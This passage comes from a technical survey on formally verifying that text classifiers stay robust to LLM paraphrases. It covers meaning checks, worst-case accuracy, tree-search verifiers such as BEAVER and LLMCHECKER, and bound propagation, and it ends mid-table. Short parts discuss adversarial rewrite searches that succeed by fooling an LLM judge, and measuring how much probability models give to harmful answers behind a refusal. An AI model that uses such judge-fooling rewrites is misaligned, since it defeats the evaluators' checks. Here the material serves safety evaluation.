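
Telling a paraphraser to preserve the meaning does not ensure that it will. Many studies therefore add a check v that compares each candidate with the source. If Y(x) is the set of candidates, the perturbation set becomes

S_v(x) = {y in Y(x) : v(x, y) = accept}.

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Texts with the same meaning imply each other, so the check tests both directions. Testing only one would miss added or dropped information. An embedding check accepts y if its embedding is close enough to that of x. An LLM judge takes both texts as input and outputs whether they mean the same thing. If its outputs vary between runs, the set varies too, so a proof needs a deterministic judge or a stored list of the judge's outputs.

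If a check accepts "The film was meant to be good" as a rewording of "The film was pretty good", a classifier can satisfy the claim only by mislabeling the new sentence.

Rejecting a valid paraphrase has a less visible effect. If the check misreads "not half bad" as criticism, it removes two of the eleven outputs in the example. The classifier is wrong on those two but correct on the other nine, so the proof succeeds. The check and the classifier are often both language models and may misread the same idioms, in which case the check removes exactly the outputs on which the classifier fails. Reporting the total probability of the rejected outputs, here 0.0393, limits the harm because the probability of the hidden failures cannot exceed it.

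Embedding checks are often unreliable for short texts. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and a panel of three LLMs confirmed the labels. For each question, he compared the embedding distance to the farthest paraphrase with the distance to the nearest edit that changed the meaning. If the paraphrase is at least as far away, no distance limit can accept every paraphrase and reject every changed meaning. This happened for about 70% of the questions with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 80% with an open-weight model. The paraphrases often rearranged the whole question, while adding a negation or changing a date altered only a word or two.

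The same test gave much better results on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. A suitable limit existed for all 64 with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the other model. Restricting the edits also helps. In an exploratory analysis of the short questions, a suitable limit existed 96.7% of the time when the paraphrases changed only things like spacing and punctuation and the candidates with changed meanings named a different entity. This fell to 45.0% when the paraphrases were full rewrites and the candidates with changed meanings altered a single attribute, such as a date. The limit behind these percentages can differ from question to question, but a real check has to use one limit for all questions, chosen without knowing which candidates are valid.

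LLM judges sometimes reject valid paraphrases and sometimes accept rewrites that change the meaning. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models that outline part of an image in response to a text query, compared its judge with human labels on 310 pairs of original and rewritten queries. Among the 100 pairs that the judge scored 3 or 4, people found only four valid paraphrases that it had wrongly rejected. Most of its errors were at the top score of 5, where it accepted changed meanings. Many of the rewritten queries came from attacks that search for wording on which a model fails. Such a search can succeed by finding a rewrite that the judge wrongly accepts instead of a paraphrase on which the model fails, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary paraphrases does not reliably predict its accuracy under attack.

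The opposite error, rejecting a rewording that keeps the meaning, seems to explain a low score in *perturber* (2026), a service that generates rewordings for testing. Its judge compared 313 pairs and often marked restructured JSON, a data format, as a changed message. *perturber* attributes the score to the judge and the small number of JSON inputs, not to the rewriting. The service also reports edit distance, because a judge that accepts only near-identical texts shows little about rewording.

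Judges also disagree. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 accepted 244 of 250 paraphrases of social media profiles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 230 of the same 250. At least 14 paraphrases therefore belong to the set under one judge but not the other, and a model that failed on only one of these would pass verification under one judge and fail it under the other. Acceptance also varies with the type of text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged 100 paraphrases of written-out reasoning from each field and accepted 98% in science but 92% in logic.

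### Average and worst-case scores

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword benchmark questions using a fixed list of instructions, each giving either a tip about structure, such as reordering clauses, or one of seven tones. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining candidate asked for the same information as the original, and an entailment model had to score the pair at least 0.75 in both directions. The accepted texts form a finite set, which they used to test 13 LLMs with deterministic decoding.

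The models answered questions rather than classifying texts, but "correct" and "incorrect" can serve as the labels. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in the original wording, on average across all wordings, in every wording (worst case), and in at least one wording (best case). TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are collections of factual questions.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Average | Worst case | Best case |
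|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 |

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 lost less than 3 points on average but almost 18 in the worst case. It stayed correct in every accepted wording for about three quarters of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. For Llama-3 8B the share was less than half, although its average rose slightly. The average doesn't show these changes because some wordings turn wrong answers into right ones. Larger models and those that reasoned at length were generally more consistent. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

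Other studies mostly report averages. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the most accurate of nine models, Gemma3-12B, scored 56.7% on the original questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its score fell to 55.5% with controlled paraphrasing and 54.3% with uncontrolled paraphrasing, a drop twice as large. Some benchmarks also select for failures. *RoParQ* (2025) kept only questions that a judge model answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often models answer ordinary questions inconsistently.

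A worst-case score cannot rise as paraphrases are added, so scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable, and Faghih and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on the true instability. But invalid paraphrases can make the figures overstate instability, because a single one can turn a robust question into a failed one. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% for TruthfulQA and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If every disagreement is an invalid paraphrase that the checks accepted, and errors are independent, a set of eight paraphrases has a 15% chance of containing at least one invalid paraphrase at the TruthfulQA error rate and a 47% chance at the GSM8K rate.

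Requiring a second LLM judge to agree raised human agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. Faghih and colleagues also measured how often the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across paraphrases. With GPT-5 as the second judge, this rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Invalid paraphrases may therefore account for a good part of strong models' apparent failures, but a much smaller part of weak models' failures.

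### A declared family as the input to a proof

Koomullil also uses finite lists of rewordings in formal proofs. He considers a search system that turns a question x into an embedding E(x) of length 1 and retrieves a document if the inner product of E(x) with the document's embedding d, also of length 1, reaches a threshold. The developer declares a family G(x), a finite list of texts that are supposed to preserve the meaning of x. The certificate records their embeddings and the largest distance from the original,

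R = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ in G(x).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much an inner product can change when one of its vectors moves:

|⟨E(x), d⟩ − ⟨E(x′), d⟩| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ · ‖d‖ ≤ R.

If the original question's similarity to the document exceeds the threshold by more than R, every declared rewording therefore retrieves the document too. With R = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, a similarity of 0.75 is enough. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms this result. The same R works for any document, including those added later, though for a single document it would be simpler to compute each rewording's similarity directly.

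The proof assumes that the declared texts preserve the meaning, an assumption Koomullil calls ParaphraseOracle. He says no mathematical proof can remove this assumption and asks developers to support it with evaluation data. The proof also takes two standard facts about inner products as axioms, one of them the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but formal proofs could replace these. The theorem applies to the recorded embeddings after rounding, with a separate allowance for the rounding error.

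The guarantee does not cover rewordings outside the list. Koomullil notes that adding a rewording can increase R but never reduce it. An auditor who extends the list therefore cannot make the bound look better than it is, but a developer could do so by leaving out awkward rewordings. This is a good reason to fix the list before computing R.

The bound is also loose. For short questions, the ten retrieved documents changed in 81–85% of question-paraphrase pairs, and R was a poor predictor of which pairs were affected. For binary classifiers, Koomullil outlines a related certificate that counts how many declared rewordings get the same label and requires a sufficient margin of agreement. It would be verification, in the sense used here, only if it required unanimous agreement.

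### When the model version changes

Updating the paraphraser can change the texts that the same instructions produce. With deterministic decoding, the new set may share no members with the old one. A proof for the old texts still holds for them but does not cover the new ones, so the developer has to run the whole check again. With sampling, the total variation distance between the two versions again bounds the difference in failure mass, but that distance is not guaranteed to be small.

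Changing the judge changes the set, even if the candidates stay the same. On GSM8K, the checks of Faghih and colleagues accepted an average of 8.44 paraphrases per problem. Also requiring GPT-5 to agree reduced this to 7.30, while requiring GPT-5.4-mini, a model from the same company, instead reduced it to 4.37. A stricter judge only removes paraphrases, so an earlier proof still holds for the smaller set, but replacing one judge with another can add paraphrases that the proof did not cover.

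Storing the accepted texts avoids the problem because the set becomes a fixed list that no longer depends on any model. However, the list gradually becomes less representative of what the current paraphraser writes. Koomullil's procedure calls for re-evaluating the paraphrase assumption every quarter and whenever the paraphraser changes. When the embeddings come from a hosted service, the certificate also records the service's responses, its configuration, and digital fingerprints of the model version and tokenizer. An auditor can then repeat the calculation without calling the service, even if the provider has withdrawn that version.

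## Checking every member by searching the probability tree

A threshold set has at most 1/τ members, but they have to be found among all the outputs the paraphraser could write. This is feasible because, by monotonicity, every prefix of a member also has a probability of at least τ. A search from the root can therefore drop any prefix with a probability below τ and still reach every member.

The search keeps a list of unfinished prefixes, starting with the empty prefix. At each step, it takes one prefix off the list and runs the paraphraser on it to get the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying each of these by the prefix's probability gives the probability of the sequence extended by that token. The search discards sequences with probability below τ, adds the remaining unfinished ones to the list, and runs the classifier on the complete ones. If a label differs from x's,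 the search has found a counterexample and can stop. If the list runs out first, the classifier gives every member the same label as x.

If outputs have at most L tokens, the search needs at most L/τ forward passes. No output can begin with two different prefixes of the same length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of one length sum to at most 1, and at most 1/τ of them can reach τ. Unfinished prefixes have between 0 and L − 1 tokens, so there are L possible lengths. The search runs the classifier at most 1/τ times. For outputs of up to 40 tokens and τ = 0.001, the limits are 40,000 forward passes and 1,000 classifier runs. Vocabulary size does not affect these limits, because one pass returns the probabilities of all next tokens.

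In the film example with τ = 0.05, the search runs the paraphraser on seven prefixes: the empty one, "The film", "The movie", and each of these two followed by "was" or "proved". The bound is 60 runs. The search drops "This picture" because its probability is 0.04. It finds no members after "The film proved", since both continuations have a probability of 0.035, but it has to run the paraphraser on that prefix to find this out. The classifier labels all six members positive, which verifies the claim for this set and again limits the failure mass to 0.1493.

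### Searching the most probable prefixes first

Wadhwa and colleagues designed BEAVER to compute sound probability bounds, but the same search can check a threshold set. BEAVER stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie. Each edge holds a token and its probability, and each node represents the sequence of tokens that leads to it. The leaves make up the frontier. Some are complete responses that BEAVER has found to have or lack the property. The rest are unresolved because they are unfinished or BEAVER has not checked them yet.

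A program called an oracle decides whether a complete response has the property. BEAVER requires only that the oracle be deterministic and take nothing but the response as input. A deterministic text classifier f can therefore serve as the basis for the oracle, which accepts a response y if f(y) = f(x) for a fixed source x. To include a meaning check, the oracle can also accept any y that the check rejects as a paraphrase of x, so that such a text does not count as a failure. Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They report no results for paraphrase, so using BEAVER for that purpose extends their method.

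At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete output, BEAVER runs the oracle on it. Otherwise it makes one forward pass and adds a new leaf for each possible next token. The total probability of the failures found so far is a lower bound on the failure mass, and adding the probability of all unresolved leaves gives an upper bound. (Wadhwa and colleagues state the bounds for the probability of an acceptable response, which is 1 minus the failure mass.) A forward pass only divides a leaf's probability among its continuations, so it changes neither bound.

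The table follows this procedure through the film example. The lower bound stays at 0 throughout.

| Most probable unresolved leaf | Probability | Action | Forward passes so far | Upper bound on failure mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | expand | 1 | 1 |
| The film | 0.70 | expand | 2 | 1 |
| The film was | 0.63 | expand | 3 | 1 |
| The film was decent | 0.378 | classify | 3 | 0.622 |
| The movie | 0.26 | expand | 4 | 0.622 |
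| The film was fairly good | 0.2205 | classify | 4 | 0.4015 |
| The movie was | 0.156 | expand | 5 | 0.4015 |
| The movie proved | 0.104 | expand | 6 | 0.4015 |
| The movie was decent | 0.0936 | classify | 6 | 0.3079 |
| The film proved | 0.07 | expand | 7 | 0.3079 |
| The movie was fairly good | 0.0546 | classify | 7 | 0.2533 |
| The movie proved decent | 0.052 | classify | 7 | 0.2013 |
| The movie proved fairly good | 0.052 | classify | 7 | 0.1493 |

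BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. By then it has checked every output more probable than ε, so the tolerance is in effect a likelihood threshold. The threshold set also includes outputs with a probability of exactly τ, so ε has to be slightly below τ to cover them.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search that starts at the root and expands one prefix per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Such a search cannot finish while an unfinished prefix with a probability above ε remains unexpanded, and BEAVER expands exactly those prefixes.

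Expanding the most probable leaf first helps when a run has to stop early. After any number of passes, the most probable prefix that BEAVER has left unexpanded is no more probable than the one any other such search would have left. If the run stops when the most probable unresolved leaf has a probability of 0.004, BEAVER has checked every output above 0.004, and the result holds for that higher threshold.

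The theorem does not guarantee the narrowest interval for the failure mass, because the width depends on the total unresolved probability, not on the largest leaf. In the film example, the seven passes have already revealed four complete outputs below the tolerance, which BEAVER leaves unchecked. Running the classifier on them would leave only "This picture" unresolved and narrow the interval to between 0.0393 and 0.0793, with no further passes. Two other selection rules were also tested, one that picks leaves at random in proportion to their probability and one that favours branches where failures have already turned up. They needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes to finish. On insecure code with the model Qwen3-4B, however, they proved 65 and 73 of 300 prompts safe, compared with 54 for BEAVER, where "safe" means that at least 90% of the probability lies on acceptable responses.

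### Measured cost and remaining uncertainty

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts per task, each with a system prompt meant to elicit misbehaviour. In the privacy task, the model completes an email address and fails if it outputs one from a public collection of Enron emails. In the code task, it continues a C or C++ program and fails if a static analyser finds an insecure pattern. In the toxicity task, it continues a sentence and fails if Detoxify gives any prefix of the continuation a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The toxicity task is the closest to paraphrase robustness because its oracle, Detoxify, is a neural text classifier.

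| Task | Maximum tokens | Tolerance | Limit L/ε | Mean forward passes | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 | 0.01 | 1,600 | 18.9 | 3.5 s |
| Insecure code | 32 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,138.5 | 132.7 s |
| Toxicity | 32 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 538.3 | 122.9 s |

The averages cover all five models, and the times are for 32 prompts run at once on one NVIDIA H100 processor, or two for the largest model. The searches used far fewer passes than the limit allows. Wadhwa and colleagues capped each run at 500 passes for privacy and 2,500 for the other tasks, so the averages are somewhat lower than they would be if every run had finished. On code, 126 of the 1,500 runs hit the cap before reaching the tolerance, compared with nine on toxicity.

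After these searches, the average interval width for the privacy task was at most 0.043 for every model. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.215 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-14B. If a paraphraser left the same amount unresolved, a classifier that classified every checked output correctly could still have a failure mass of 22% to 39%.

Paraphrase would probably be harder to check than toxicity for outputs of the same length and variety. Under the toxicity oracle, a response that has become toxic stays toxic, so BEAVER can stop exploring a branch at its first toxic prefix. A sentiment classifier can change its label as a sentence continues, for example from "The film was not" to "The film was not half bad", so the search has to wait for complete outputs. But it then runs the classifier far less often, which matters because running Detoxify on every node took 73% of the time in the toxicity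 task.

Lowering the tolerance narrows the interval only slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-4B with a budget large enough for every run to finish.

| Task | Tolerance | Mean forward passes | Mean width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 218.5 | 0.393 |
| Insecure code | 0.001 | 1,160.5 | 0.247 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 6,125.5 | 0.153 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 81.9 | 0.268 |
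| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561.3 | 0.224 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,067.5 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many forward passes but narrows the toxicity interval by only about 0.045. If that trend continued, getting the width below 0.05 would take three more reductions and over a million passes per prompt.

Much of the unresolved probability is spread over responses that say the same thing in different words. In a further test, reasoning models generated a chain of thought before answering a toxic request, and BEAVER searched the possible answers that followed each chain. Among chains that contained a decision to refuse, BEAVER proved the answer safe for 45 of 103 from one model and for only one of 301 from another. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that a refusal can continue in many phrasings, each below the tolerance. Paraphrasers are meant to produce varied wordings,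 so one with many good rewordings has the same problem.

The comparison method, a sampling verifier, draws complete responses at random, checks each new one, and adds that response's exact probability to the resolved total, so its bounds are also sound. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky (less than 90% of the probability on acceptable responses) as the sampler did, with 4.4 times fewer passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer passes. On privacy, both methods sorted the prompts almost identically, but the sampler needed 13 times as many passes. A repeated response doesn't tighten the sampler's bounds but still takes one pass per token. Storing results for earlier prefixes would reduce the difference in passes.

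Sampling with exact probabilities can also prove a claim about every member of a threshold set, but only once the total unresolved probability is below τ. Each member has probability at least τ, so none can then remain unseen. Sampling cannot reach this point at τ = 0.001 when the intervals are as wide as those for toxicity.

### Pruning can lose members

A vocabulary can contain about 150,000 tokens, so adding a leaf for every continuation would quickly fill memory. The implementation used in the experiments therefore keeps only the tokens selected by top-p at 0.99, at most 500 of them per step, and at most 10,000 unresolved leaves in total. It counts the probability of everything it drops as unresolved, so the interval still contains the true value.

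For a claim about every member, however, this pruning can leave some members unchecked. At any step, top-p at 0.99 can drop a token with a probability of up to 0.01. If a prefix has a probability of 0.5 and the rule drops a next token with a probability of 0.008, the resulting sequence has a probability of 0.004, four times the tolerance of 0.001. If the dropped token is the end marker, that sequence is already a complete output. This can happen after any prefix more probable than 0.1. It cannot happen at a tolerance of 0.01, as in the privacy task, because no dropped sequence can be more probable than 0.01.

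The other two limits matter less. A token outside the top 500 has a probability of at most 1/501, so the search would lose a member at ε = 0.001 only if a prefix more probable than 0.5 were followed by an almost flat distribution. The cap of 10,000 leaves is harmless at this tolerance. The probabilities of all leaves sum to at most 1, so the least probable of more than 10,000 leaves is below 0.0001.

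In the film example, a search for τ = 0.03 that prunes with top-p at 0.93 checks eight outputs and finds no failure. But the pruning removes "The film was not half bad", which has a probability of 0.0315 and so belongs to the threshold set. That output fails, so it would be false to conclude that no member does, although the reported interval for the failure mass, 0 to 0.0793, is correct.

Discarding a sequence only when its own probability is below τ avoids this problem. The forward pass has already computed that probability, so the test takes almost no extra work. No unresolved leaf is a prefix of another, so at most 1/τ of them can have probability τ or higher, which keeps memory use small.

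The search needs a further margin because the server can return slightly different probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same run, these differences changed the category of three to six of 300 prompts. If each token's log probability can shift by at most g, the log probability of an output of L tokens can shift by at most Lg, so a search down to τ·e^(−Lg) covers every member on every run. For g = 0.01, L = 25 and τ = 0.001, that limit is about 0.00078.

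### Truncated support as a Markov chain

To verify a sampling support, the search follows every token the truncation rule permits, however unlikely the sequence becomes. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built trees this way with a tool called LLMCHECKER. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a formal language for questions such as how likely a system is to ever reach a given state.

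LLMCHECKER uses what Gross and colleagues call α-k-bounded generation, which combines top-p and top-k. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has k tokens. The resulting tree becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next. Each state records a text, its length and a whole-number score from a user-supplied function, such as a count of gendered words. At each step, the probability of the dropped tokens goes to a terminal state that the chain never leaves. The program Storm then computes the exact probability that the chain reaches a state with a given score.

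For a classifier under paraphrase, the score could be 1 for a complete output that the classifier mislabels and 0 for anything else. If the chain never reaches a score of 1, no output in the tree is a failure. A real sampler rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens, but LLMCHECKER does not. Rescaling does not change which outputs are possible, so a failure probability of exactly zero verifies the sampler's entire support. A result above zero is the total probability of failure before rescaling.

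With α = 0.93 and k = 3, the chain for the film example contains the same eight safe outputs as top-p at 0.93, and its terminal states have the remaining 0.0793 of the probability.

Gross and colleagues analysed gendered language, sentiment, readability and similarity to a copyrighted text. The table gives a selection of their runs.

| Model | α | k | New tokens | States | Time to build the tree | Time in Storm |
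|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 499 | 29 s | 0.5 s |
| Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 32,000 | 2 | 9,637 | 637 s | 15 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 690 | 119 s | 0.24 s |
| Gemma-2B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 2,662 s | 55 s |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 23,023 s | 25,020 s |
| Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 59 s | 0.4 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 1,781 s | 91 s |

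The run with Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours for five tokens, and Storm took over half of that time. A test of finished outputs would not need Storm, because adding up the probabilities of the failing leaves gives the same answer, but building the tree alone took more than six hours.

The ten-token runs were feasible because their settings discard so much of the probability. If each step keeps 60%, ten steps keep 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and can keep less where the three-token limit takes effect. A result of zero on such a tree verifies a sampler with the same settings but is almost no evidence about the model without truncation. Even in the two-token runs, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 reduced the reported probability of male-gendered text from 0.005 to 0.004.

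BEAVER can also search a truncated and rescaled distribution, which narrows its intervals considerably. Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8, top-k at 20 and the tolerance still at 0.001. The average interval width fell from 0.248 to 0.011 on code and from 0.224 to 0.036 on toxicity. The searches took about 305 passes on each task, down from 1,134 on code and 558 on toxicity. These bounds apply only to the sampler with those settings, not to the original distribution. They also do not verify the sampler's full support, because some permitted outputs still fall below the tolerance.

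### Small trees and one-sided bounds

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same α-k rule to measure how much probability a model gives to harmful answers when its most likely answer is a refusal. Its main settings for guiding searches are α = 0.99, k = 2 and eight tokens, which gives at most 256 leaves. The search processes all prefixes of the same length as a batch, so the tree takes eight rounds of computation instead of up to 255. A threshold search can batch prefixes the same way, since it has to expand every prefix above τ anyway.

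All discarded probability goes to a state labelled "unknown". The total probability of the harmful leaves is therefore a lower bound on the probability that an LLM judge would find the first eight tokens harmful, and adding the unknown probability gives an upper bound. If two tokens are always enough to reach 99%, the unknown probability is at most 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Kapoor and colleagues note that this guarantee fails if the limit of k tokens keeps any step from reaching α. With k = 2, that seems likely to happen often.

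Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all refused 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but the probability of harmful output in their trees ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Across requests disguised in various ways, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 with the share of harmful responses among 100 random samples. Such a small tree might therefore help choose which source texts to examine first, but it cannot verify a 25-token paraphrase, because the first eight tokens may have a different label from the finished sentence.

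Other methods search only for failures. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum is a sound lower bound on the total probability of harm whatever order the search follows, so they can guide the search with a heuristic without losing the guarantee. Their heuristic favours prefixes that are probable and that produce model activations similar to those of known harmful responses. They also assume that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues. A search for classifier failures would have to drop that assumption and label complete outputs.

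This approach can find much rarer failures than sampling can. With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, random sampling found no harmful response to any of the four requests that Nazeri and colleagues tested. Their search gave lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The upper bounds, which came from random samples, ranged from about 0.04 to 0.28 with 95% confidence, leaving a wide gap in which the true probability could lie.

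A positive lower bound comes with a failing text, and that text refutes a robustness claim for any perturbation set containing it. But a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is outside the threshold set with τ = 0.001, and finding no failure does not prove the claim. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, it proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. The method cannot prove any prompt safe.

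### Access, source texts and output length

All of these searches need token probabilities, but a service that lists only the most probable tokens may be enough for a threshold search. No unlisted token can be more probable than the least probable listed token. If the prefix's probability multiplied by that listed token's probability is below τ, the search can safely ignore every unlisted token.

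The result of each search also applies to only one source text, because changing one word of x can change every probability in the tree. In the toxicity and code tasks, running many searches in parallel reduced the average time to between four and five seconds per prompt. At that rate, searching 1,000 source texts would take a little over an hour, but the results would apply only to those texts.

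Length and entropy are harder to overcome. Suppose a paraphraser chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 25 steps. With τ = 0.001, the search expands every prefix of up to nine tokens, which takes 1,023 passes. It discards all longer prefixes because their probabilities fall below τ, so it never reaches a complete output. The threshold set is empty, and all of the probability remains unresolved.

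If τ is low enough for the search to reach complete outputs, the search can take an enormous number of passes. If every step offers B equally likely tokens, a search that covers all outputs of N tokens needs 1 + B + … + B^(N−1) = (B^N − 1)/(B − 1) passes. The table applies this formula to outputs of 25 tokens, treating a fractional B as an average. The times assume 240 passes per second, roughly the overall rate in the insecure-code experiments.

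| Branching factor | Probability of each output | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 470 | 2 seconds |
| 1.55 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 104,000 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 39 hours |
| 2.53 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.8 × 10⁹ | about a year |

Cheng and colleagues measured the values 1.55 and 2.53 for two instruction-tuned models on sentence completion. Real probabilities are uneven, so a search can often resolve a good part of the total much sooner. Still, a modest difference in how freely two models write can mean that a search takes a few minutes for one and is impractical for the other. The optimality theorem rules out a faster search only among methods that expand one prefix at a time, so methods that analyze many outputs together might still be faster.

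## Proving robustness without listing the members

When an input has many good wordings, a trillion outputs can have likelihoods above a low threshold, too many for any search to check. A proof could still cover them by handling many outputs in one step, as image verifiers do with a ball of codes. One approach encloses the set in a larger, simpler set that a verifier can process as a whole. Another replaces the LLM with a paraphraser simple enough for exact computation.

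### A list of tokens for each position

The simplest enclosure lists the permitted tokens at each position and allows every combination. In the film example, the lists contain three openings, two verbs and three final phrases, which give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The paraphraser produces eleven of them but never the other seven, such as "This picture proved decent". For τ = 0.05, each list shrinks to two phrases, so the enclosure has eight combinations, while the set itself has six members. The two extra texts, "The film proved decent" and "The film proved fairly good", each have a probability of only 0.035. The eight combinations are exactly the outputs that top-p permits at 0.93, so one proof covers both sets.

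If a classifier is proved robust on the enclosure, it is also robust on the original set, because the enclosure contains every member of that set. A failed proof does not show that the classifier fails on the original set, because the failure may come from a phrase outside it. For example, if the set contains only "not bad" and "really good", the enclosure also contains "not good" and "really bad". A classifier should label these two phrases negative, but doing so makes the proof fail. If a verifier returns a failing combination, one forward pass of the paraphraser gives its probability. The failure is real if this probability is at least τ, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

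Research on synonym substitution uses enclosures of this kind as the perturbation set itself. *S-GBT* (2026) treats the nearest neighbours in embedding space as each word's synonyms and requires the classifier to assign the same label to every combination of substitutions. With eight synonyms for each of 20 words, there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations.

Interval bound propagation checks all the combinations in one calculation. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) credits two groups with using it for certified text classifiers in 2019. At each position, the method takes the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate among the listed tokens. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. If the final range for the correct label's score minus the other label's score is entirely above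 zero, no combination is a failure. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of combinations.

Suppose the film classifier adds a score for each phrase and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. "The film" scores 0.2, "The movie" and "This picture" 0.1, "was" 0, "proved" 0.3, "decent" 1.0, "fairly good" 1.5 and "not half bad" −1.2. At τ = 0.05, the scores in the three lists range from 0.1 to 0.2, 0 to 0.3 and 1.0 to 1.5. Every total therefore lies between 1.1 and 2.0, which proves that the classifier labels all eight combinations positive.

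Intervals are exact for a sum of independent terms, but in a neural network they ignore dependencies between neurons. If two neurons are always equal and take values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess grows from layer to layer and can produce false alarms even when the enclosure contains no failures.

### Insertions and reordering

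Listing the possible tokens at each position works well only if the rewordings align word for word. Suppose the set contains "The film was decent" and "A decent film", with one token per word. The lists are "The" or "A", "film" or "decent", "was" or "film", and "decent" or the end marker. They allow 16 combinations, including "The decent film decent" and "A film was". Inserting one word near the start shifts every later word, so for free paraphrases most of the content words appear on most of the lists. A robustness proof would then require the classifier to give the same label to scrambled text.

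Compiling the lists is also difficult. An LLM's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so finding every token that can occur at position 20 of some member may require the same tree search the enclosure was meant to avoid. Random sampling can find some of these tokens but can miss others, and a proof based on incomplete lists does not cover the whole set.

Certificates for edit distance allow words to change position. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional classifier, an older and simpler design than a transformer. Dividing the classifier's margin by this bound gives a number of edits that cannot change the label.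 On AG-News, a news dataset, the method verified correct answers for 38.80% of texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Turning "The film was pretty good" into "The movie was decent" takes three edits even if each edit can replace a whole word. *CERT-ED* (2024) also certifies edit distance, but for a smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

### What transformer verifiers can handle

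Transformers are harder to bound than earlier networks because attention multiplies uncertain quantities. An attention layer computes how much one word influences another by multiplying a key vector computed from the first word by a query vector computed from the second, and both vectors can vary if both words can.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built what they believed to be the first verifier for this architecture. They bound each product with linear functions of its factors, so later layers keep some information about how the values depend on the input. For example, when x and y are between 0 and 1, their upper bound on xy is x.

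The tests used small sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, trained from scratch with a simplified normalization step. One word's embedding could move within a ball while the rest of the sentence stayed fixed. The table shows the average certified radius for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words each. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label.

| Layers | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
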